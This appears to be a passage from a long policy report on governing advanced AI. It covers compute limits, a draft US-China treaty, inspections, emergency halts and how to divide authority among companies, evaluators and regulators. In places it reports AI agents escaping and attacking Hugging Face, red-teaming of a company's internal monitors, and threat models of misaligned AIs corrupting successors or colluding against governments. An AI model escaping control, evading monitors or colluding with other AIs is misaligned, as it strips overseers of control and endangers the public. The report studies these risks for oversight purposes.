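The plan would work only for a limited time, because AI training is becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and governments can find any group of more than 100. Developers would need a thousandfold improvement to train it unnoticed, which would take about six years at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one. The same trend weakens the thresholds in California's and the EU's laws, which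 are based on the number of operations used in training.

Deleting a dangerous model after it has been trained may not help, because developers make many copies of the weights during training and can copy them like any other file. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes a model that can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Anthropic's models have met the company's own threshold for automated research, which is a different test. If they also meet Barnett's definition, governments have already missed the easiest chance to intervene, and would have to monitor how companies use certain models as well as what they train.

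Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends that governments act early, with measures that do not halt development. They should find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They should keep chip manufacturing in a few places and pay for research into monitoring methods that even a hostile state could not fool. They should also require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and could station permanent inspectors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

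The argument's weakness is that an invisible point of no return can justify almost any early action at any time. It is more persuasive for measures that would be useful anyway. A government that knows where the chips are can enforce its export controls and find illegal data centres, even if it never wants to restrain AI. Barnett's suggestion to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, and steer them towards cloud services, has a bigger drawback. It would make chips easier to track, but universities and start-ups would depend more on a few large cloud companies, some of which are frontier developers themselves.

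If these measures failed, the remaining options would be desperate. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers stopping an escaped AI by shutting down the global internet or by using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Either could cause a disaster of its own, and might not work.

### Expertise, speed, capture and abuse

A regulator does not need to understand a model as well as its developer does. Trump said in September that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex, and governments do lack experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. But a regulator can require the developer to prove its case, and can hire enough specialists to recognise a bad argument. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report with a small team and a relatively light review. The AI Security Institute, CAISI and the National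 Security Agency already employ people who can do similar work.

The objection that government is too slow applies more to legislatures than to government as a whole. The House report that Johnson called obsolete was less than two years old, but the Commerce Department withdrew two models overnight. Congress could set the duties and powers in law and let an agency update the technical details. A law that requires monitoring of every agent with access to model weights will last longer than one that names a benchmark.

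A regulator may end up serving the companies it oversees, because they have better information than its officials, money for lobbying, and jobs to offer those officials when they leave. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, and mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. The Super Intelligence Force's charter warns against both regulatory capture and overregulation, but its stated purpose is to keep America leading the world in AI. Clayton has rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that "the risk of not being first is high".

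The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power in the United States and keeping it safe. Congress abolished it in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted, and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. Congress could likewise give the promotion and safety of AI to separate agencies before an accident happens.

Leaders could also misuse strong powers. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could secretly give one political party early access to the best models and deny it to the other, or block a company's release while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract when it restricted the company's models. The restriction may have been justified, but because the process was secret,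 people who suspected revenge had no good way to find out.

The think tank still wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with required disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It would also help if an order to halt expired after, for example, 30 days unless a judge extended it. The government could then act on the day it learned of a danger, but would soon have to show its evidence to a judge it could not remove. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. A company with a safe model would lose a month, and an official who wanted to punish a company would have to explain the order in court.

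## Which governments would have to agree, and on what

An order to halt a project protects people only if nobody else carries on with the same work. A company under strict rules can open a laboratory abroad or rent computers there, and its foreign rivals can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

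A six-month pause would be useful, since it is about four times as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026. But the government that paused would then have to resume development or let a developer it cannot inspect take the lead. Governments face much the same temptation to race as companies do, and no higher authority can pass a law to stop them.

### Which states have leverage

Several countries without a leading developer could still make ASI harder to build. The figures on chips below come from Scher and colleagues.

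| Source of leverage | Who has it | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The United States and China | Stop a training run or a release within days | Each fears that the other will continue |
| AI chips | Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors; South Korea and the United States, which lead in memory and chip design | Sell new chips only to buyers who accept monitoring | Chips already sold keep working |
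| Chip machinery | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of a machine needed for the most advanced chips | Stop a country from building its own advanced chip plants | It takes years to have much effect |
| Large data centres | The United States and China, and hosts such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | Inspect or disconnect the chips on their territory | Customers can move to another host |
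| Markets and diplomatic weight | The European Union, India, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council | Restrict sales, support or block sanctions, and persuade other states to join | A developer may not need their customers |

Only the governments in the first and fourth rows can stop work that is already under way. The chip-making countries' power takes longer to have an effect, but it is unusually concentrated because two or three plants probably make most of the world's AI chips.

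Using this power can also weaken it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. It also reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own supply, and that he thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the United States and its allies could still offer chips in exchange for inspections, but the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve. China can also retaliate: it has banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States before, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes the ban's suspension as temporary.

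Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

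Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty that would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. One of them, Peter Barnett, also wrote *The Closing Window*.

The United States and China would join first and form an executive council. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinated inspections. Other countries would join later, and the council could admit some of them as members. Countries in the treaty could keep and buy AI chips under supervision. Those outside it could not buy chips or the machinery to make them, and might face sanctions.

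| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
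| Keeping AI chips together | More computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in declared data centres that inspectors monitor |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the computing threshold in California's law and a tenth of the EU's, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as best guesses, set it this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

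The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so illegal training on an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit would be very slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Training could easily start and finish between monthly visits, so the draft requires continuous monitoring by methods such as resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

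### Secret projects

Satellites can identify a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to compare sales records with declared chips, interview technicians and rely on whistleblowers. The treaty would protect whistleblowers' families with offers of asylum.

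At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a government that hid 1,000 H100s would need just over three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. But the computing needed to reach a given result keeps falling. Even at a threefold drop each year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the same result would need a 27th of the computing after three years, and the hidden chips could produce it in about six weeks.

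The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. A steady decline in computing needs would give inspectors some warning, but a single invention can cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which would normally take roughly two years of progress.

This ban would be much harder to check than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview those few hundred and track their jobs. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and someone with a good idea might need only a few colleagues and ordinary computers to develop it.

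Progress in AI has made the problem worse. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Interviews with researchers reveal less when AI does more of their work. Slow cables don't help either, because they only restrict training, and a model doing research is already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that in that situation governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. A treaty signed now would need such controls from the start, at least for the most capable models.

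The procedure for surprise inspections has a more basic flaw, which is that either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the executive council, made up of China and the United States, approved the inspection by consensus. The draft borrows the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Under that rule, an inspection would go ahead unless both countries opposed it. The draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which could raise a suspicion but might not be able to confirm or dismiss it.

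### Violations and withdrawal

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

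This might deter a small country. It is much less credible between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate regardless of what they had signed. The consensus rule would also let either country block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The treaty could therefore help two governments that wanted to stop and did not trust each other, but it could not force either one to stop.

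The same limit applies to withdrawal. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A leader leaving to build ASI would have little reason to comply, and one who kept control of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as off switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make leaving much less attractive, but they would also give hackers a very valuable target.

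The treaty would come in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. Once the treaty was in force, governments would register the largest data centres first. The draft allows 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but according to one of its appendices, registering the smallest would take until the second year. Governments would lift the restrictions only after meeting conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

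### Weaker agreements

Governments could agree on much less and still reduce some risks.

Shared testing suits dangers that two governments both want to avoid, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. The governments could agree on the tests and exchange results without handing over their models. Neither could be sure that the other had tested its best model, so the results would be little help in detecting a secret ASI project.

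Notifying other governments of incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI took about a week to connect the peak of the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. If agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might blame the US government long before the company knew what had happened. A quick call from Washington could help, but only if someone there already knew about the escape, so international notification depends on strict domestic reporting rules.

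Agreed thresholds would go further by committing each country to stop when a model reached a certain ability. They would be less intrusive than counting chips, but each government would have to trust the other's tests. A model would also already exist by the time a test showed it had reached the threshold.

A joint project would let countries build ASI together instead of racing. Its members would still worry about secret national projects, so it would need many of the same inspections as a ban. The members would also have to agree on when to slow down and who would control the result.

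### Where the talks stand

In September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November, according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

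Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge covers how armies use AI but not how companies develop it, so both countries could keep it while racing to build ASI.

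These steps resemble parts of the first two stages that Scher and colleagues describe. Agreed limits on training would be a much bigger step, and Trump and Xi talk about the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

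Nuclear diplomacy gives little reason to expect a quick treaty on superintelligence. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought but made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Governments also know far less about monitoring AI training than about counting warheads.

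China's own binding rules focus on services for the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research, and the EU's law has the same weakness.

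The United Nations involves the rest of the world. In August 2025, its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups then met in Geneva for two days of talks, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed.

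In September the panel assessed the Hugging Face incident. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The UN Security Council is responsible for collective security and can impose sanctions. But the panel can only advise, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

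### The call for a prohibition

Tens of thousands of people have signed an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. Scher and colleagues report that the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

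People can support the statement without supporting the treaty. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, but nobody knows which training run would produce it, so a government that wanted to be sure of preventing it would have to stop development much earlier. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a limit that many existing models already exceed. Someone who signed the statement might have expected to give up a distant and frightening technology without also losing next year's better coding assistant.

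Requiring scientific consensus before lifting a ban could also keep the ban in place for decades, because researchers disagree so much about the risks. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI could outperform people at every task.

Opponents of a prohibition have several arguments:

- **People would lose the benefits.** In the earlier example, which counted only the benefits of superintelligence, any delay longer than eight years did more harm than good. A ban lasting decades needs a higher estimate of the danger, or needs to count the deaths themselves as well as the lost benefits.
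- **A short pause might be enough.** AI could soon do much of the research needed to make its successors safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to try.
- **A ban could help authoritarian governments.** It would require them to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that, without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This danger depends on somebody learning to control it, which they consider unlikely on the current path, but failure to control it would be worse still.
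- **Progress could jump when the ban ended.** Chips and ideas might accumulate in the meantime. The draft would let the council limit chip production and would restrict the relevant research, but only while countries obeyed it.

The most practical objection is that a partial ban could leave the least careful developers in front. Scher and colleagues want every country to take part for this reason. The objection is a good argument against a permanent national ban but a weak one against starting negotiations, since governments could delay their limits until enough others had joined.

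### What say other countries should have

Most countries have no frontier developer, but a loss of control would endanger their people too. The draft treaty would give these countries little power. The United States and China could amend it by themselves, unless they had admitted other countries to the council. Members outside the council could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them.

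There are good reasons to let the United States and China impose an emergency halt, since a small council can act quickly and a treaty that either country rejected would fail. But these reasons don't justify letting the two countries decide alone when it is safe to resume, because they would gain most from resuming and everyone would share the danger.

Other countries also need a reason to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI treaty could similarly promise affordable access to approved models and computing. Otherwise, the AI treaty might look like a way for two rich countries to protect their lead.

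Scientific advice could give these governments some influence, but only if they trust it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific advisory bodies must be free from political influence and understand political realities. Bengio's support for a prohibition could make some governments doubt the UN panel's neutrality, so publishing dissenting opinions alongside its conclusions would help.

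A workable compromise would let the council tighten limits immediately but require two-thirds of all members to approve loosening them. Countries with no developer of their own could then block a reckless decision to resume development, but not delay an emergency halt. However, some governments might withhold their votes to win unrelated concessions, which could delay useful technology.

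## Dividing authority among them

A treaty council that can tighten limits at once but needs wide agreement to loosen them treats stopping and starting as separate decisions. The same separation helps divide authority within a country. No state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement that the Dutch government published in November. That claim is easy to endorse because it assigns no one a responsibility. Someone designing oversight also has to settle who has the final say at each decision point.

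### Six questions and four rights

A designer can start by asking the same six questions about every decision point.

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Who has the information? | Make them share it with everyone who has a role |
| Who has the skill to judge it? | Ask for their advice |
| Who bears the loss if it goes wrong? | Give them, or someone who acts for them, a way to stop it |
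| Who can act in time? | Let them stop the work in an emergency |
| Who can enforce a refusal? | Give lasting vetoes only to them |
| Who answers to the people affected? | Let them settle disagreements |

The answers are usually different people, so "having a say" has to mean something different for each. Someone with the right to be told receives the evidence but cannot change the decision. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision maker must answer in writing. Someone with a veto can block a step but cannot order one. Only the decision maker can choose among all the options.

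The authority to stop an activity and the authority to restart it should sometimes go to different people. When OpenAI's monitor raised its alert on 27 June, the on-call staff had the information and skill to decide, and a pause would have done little harm, so any one of them should have been able to stop the test. But OpenAI had days to consider the July restart, and a mistake would hurt organisations that had no part in the test, so somebody outside the team should have had a veto.

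### A company that wants AI to run most of its research

Suppose a company wants its staff to set broad aims and read the results, while AI agents choose the experiments, run them and write the training code for the next model. Anthropic is already moving in this direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

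Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends partly on what Chan and colleagues call *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds research capacity, but the remaining problems get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1, because the added capacity outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. The data are limited, however, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this speedup.

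The six questions have fairly clear answers for this company. Its own researchers have the information, and they and a small number of outside evaluators and government testers have the skill to judge it. If a misaligned model corrupted its successors, the harm could fall on nearly everyone, with the company bearing only a small part of it. Planning takes months, so outsiders can judge the plan before the work starts, but once the agents are running, only people and monitors on the spot can react quickly enough. A government can enforce a refusal, and a regulator answers to courts and a legislature.

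The allocation below follows from those answers. No US law requires such permission today, and the deadlines are suggestions.

| Who | Right | What they receive | When | If they stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Decides whether to apply, and can stop at any time | Everything | Continuously | Nothing starts |
| Its staff | Told, and can advise the regulator directly | The plan, the safety argument and earlier objections | Day 1, and at each major change | The regulator interviews some of them anyway |
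| Embedded evaluator | Advises, and can pause the work for seven days | Models, logs, the unredacted safety argument and free contact with staff | From day 1, with a report due by day 30 | The application waits until an evaluator reports |
| National regulator | Can veto the start and each expansion | The full application, the evaluator's report and staff objections | Application on day 1 and report by day 30, with a decision due by day 60 | The work does not start |
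| Other governments | Told, and can advise | The project's scale, safeguards and incidents, but not its research methods | Day 1, and within 24 hours of any escape | The regulator decides without their advice |

Dario Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Sixty days would fit within that period, and the company could prepare its application while it waited.

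**Evidence.** Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what outsiders need to know about models that do sensitive work inside a company. They would start with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
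- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

For this case, the regulator should also ask how the company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. Chan and colleagues want such figures because they would help outsiders estimate *r*. The evaluator and the regulator could receive the details, and the public could read a summary.

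Written answers are not enough because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders may be unable to check them. They describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The evaluator should spend part of its 30 days on a similar attack, using the permissions the research agents would have.

A company also should not be the only one to decide when it has automated enough of its research to need permission. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded a factor of two. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's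 redacted assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it probably already had. Anthropic has since said that it has met the threshold.

None of this was necessarily dishonest, because Anthropic's central estimate in August was just under two. But a company with a product to launch has a reason to judge that a borderline figure is below the trigger. The evaluator should therefore be able to declare that the company has reached the trigger, and the company should then have to apply unless the regulator disagrees.

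**Renewal.** Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. That seems reasonable now. But if progress were ten times faster, 90 days would bring as much progress as 900 days do today, or about two and a half years. For each report to cover as much progress as it does now, a new one would be needed every nine days, which is too little time for anyone to review it properly.

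A fast enough company would make any fixed reporting deadline useless, so each permission should expire after 90 days or an agreed amount of progress, whichever comes first. If the regulator needs 60 days to judge an extension, the company would have to slow down or wait. Chan and colleagues include limits on how far capabilities can rise in a given period among the options governments should consider.

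### When they disagree or do not answer

If the regulator wants to approve a plan that the evaluator advises against, it should have to publish its reasons and send any secret ones to a committee of legislators. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. A duty to answer gives the findings some influence without giving an unelected organisation the final decision. For the same reason, the evaluator's pause ends after seven days unless the regulator extends it.

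If the evaluator is satisfied but some staff object, the regulator should hear the staff in private before it decides. If the regulator refuses approval, the company can ask a court whether the refusal followed the law and the evidence, but it cannot proceed with the work while the court decides.

Other governments have the weakest position, although their citizens share the danger. The regulator must answer these governments' objections but can approve the project anyway. A treaty could give them a veto. Until one exists, they would have to rely on other leverage, such as control over chips or markets.

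The rules should say what happens when the regulator misses a deadline for a decision, as small agencies do. If silence counted as approval, a company could get its way by overwhelming the regulator with paperwork. Treating silence as refusal would prevent this, but the regulator could then block a project without ever explaining why. The company should therefore be able to ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date, but not to order approval.

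### Emergencies

In an emergency, the company's on-call staff, the evaluator and the regulator should each be able to stop the agents without asking the others. Restarting should require the regulator's consent, because a mistaken restart may do permanent harm, while a mistaken stop usually delays work by a few days.

Companies sometimes stop without being ordered to, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but public safety should not depend on how strongly a chief executive reacts to such an event. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

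The regulator also needs a way to stop the work if the company refuses to or has lost control of its systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare with data centre operators to pause specific automated research jobs, which would do far less damage than cutting the power to a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks. But somebody has to build the system for this and rehearse using it beforehand. In the July letter, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down, Fortune (2026) reported.

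Emergency powers tempt their holders to keep the emergency going. The 30-day limit proposed earlier for orders to halt would help here too.

### Why extra reviewers help less than they seem to

The allocation gives only the regulator a lasting veto. Giving several reviewers such a veto may seem safer. If three reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous projects, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous projects get past all three (0.2³).

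But suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases, a shared blind spot makes all three reviewers miss the danger. Each still misses 20% overall, so each must miss about 11% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three miss a dangerous project is then 10.1% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³), more than twelve times what it would be if their errors were independent. Adding reviewers barely lowers this chance, while each extra veto blocks more safe projects. The last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of safe projects, independently of the others.

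| Reviewers, each with a veto | Dangerous projects missed, if independent | Dangerous projects missed, with the shared blind spot | Safe projects blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost none | 10.0% | 65% |

Shrinking the reviewers' shared blind spot helps much more than adding reviewers. If the blind spot covered 5% of dangerous cases instead of 10%, and each reviewer still missed 20% overall, three reviewers would together miss 5.4%. Adding seven reviewers without shrinking the blind spot would leave the share missed at about 10%.

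Reviewers share a blind spot when they rely on the same evidence, such as a company's own test results, and they can also share one when they use the same tools. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that AI systems controlled by different groups are likely to have had broadly similar training. She worries that badly misaligned systems working for the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. A more ordinary version of the problem would arise if the company, the evaluator and the regulator all used the same model to read the agents' logs, because all three could miss whatever that model missed.

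Giving reviewers different work is therefore better than asking them all to review the same file. In the example, staff know how people actually use the agents, the evaluator tries to defeat the monitoring, and the regulator can compare the company with its competitors.

If blocking a project required objections from two of the three reviewers rather than one, they would wrongly block 2.8% of safe projects instead of 27%. But with the shared blind spot, they would miss 13.1% of dangerous projects instead of 10.1%.

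If 10 projects in 100 are dangerous, individual vetoes catch an extra 0.3 dangerous projects on average and block about 22 more safe ones. That trade is worth making only if letting a dangerous project through does more than about 74 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait, failure did 20 times as much harm as delay, so the two-vote rule would be better. Individual vetoes would be better if failure were ten times as bad as in that example.

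### Five positions on who should have authority

The same six questions can help compare the main positions in the public debate.

| Position | Information | Skill | Loss borne or represented | Speed | Enforcement | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Best | Best | A small share | Minutes to days | Only over itself | Owners and directors |
| Independent audit | Good while access lasts | Good | None beyond its own share | Days to weeks | None | Funders and readers |
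| Binding regulation | Whatever the law demands | Limited, but it can hire | The national public's | Days to months | Strong at home | Courts and legislature |
| State control | Full | Depends on who stays | The national public's | Days | Strong at home | Voters, if they can see it |
| International prohibition | Chips and large sites | Specialist inspectors | Almost everyone's | Years to set up | Depends on the great powers | Member governments |

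Supporters of **self-government** can argue that the people who build a system notice its faults first and can change their own rules much faster than a legislature can amend a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei favours regulation but concedes part of this argument. He writes that a fixed list of requirements can omit some of the biggest risks and lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little.

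This position depends on mistakes staying small enough to learn from. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the White House accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports.

**Independent auditors** have no product to launch, and using them does not create a government power that officials could abuse. But audits rely on companies caring enough about a bad report to change their plans. Companies may often do so, but an auditor cannot stop one that would accept the embarrassment rather than delay a launch.

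Amodei proposes **binding regulation** based on the Federal Aviation Administration. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The best argument for this is that a developer bears only a small share of the harm it might cause, so even an honest one may go ahead when society would prefer to wait.

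Supporters of this power believe that officials can learn enough to recognise a bad safety argument, and that the danger will grow slowly enough for them to act. Amodei mainly discusses blocking a model's deployment or release. The power would also have to cover internal use to apply to the company in the example.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. This argument is the best case for state control, since few people would let a private company own nuclear weapons. It assumes that officials would be more careful than executives and that voters could find out if they were not.

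Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or government ownership. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because earlier information technologies could not build their own successors.

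An **international prohibition** makes sense if nobody can yet control a superintelligence, because dividing authority over it carefully would then achieve little. The Team Human campaign asks for something more modest, an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Supporters of a prohibition have to believe that reliable safety methods are a long way off and that inspectors could catch secret projects.

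Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI could improve itself, and AI researchers are divided on this, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group, has challenged the claim that recursive self-improvement will lead to an all-powerful AI, and repeats the point in a critique of Anthropic's interest in a pause (IGP, 2026).

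*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that governments should restrict what AI is able to do and which secrets it can learn, rather than how intelligent it becomes, because real experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. Chan and colleagues agree that slow processes could hold AI back, such as training runs, which can take three months or more. But they suggest that a company might repeatedly improve an existing model without a new run.

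If progress stays near its present pace, a regulator with ordinary deadlines could probably keep up. At ten times that pace, 60-day reviews would come far too late unless the law limited the speed of development, and the case for a prohibition would be much stronger. A legislature could prepare for either case by deciding now which powers apply at which measured pace. For example, it could require reporting at today's rate, prior permission at twice that rate, and an automatic halt at four times. Agreeing on these thresholds before a company reaches them matters more than the exact figures.

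### Keeping the overseer from taking the technology

An overseer powerful enough to control superintelligence might also be able to seize it, and companies present a similar danger. Cotra argues that an intelligence explosion could give the leading developer unprecedented power. For example, a company that worked at ten times today's pace for three months before its nearest rival caught on would gain 30 months' worth of progress. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

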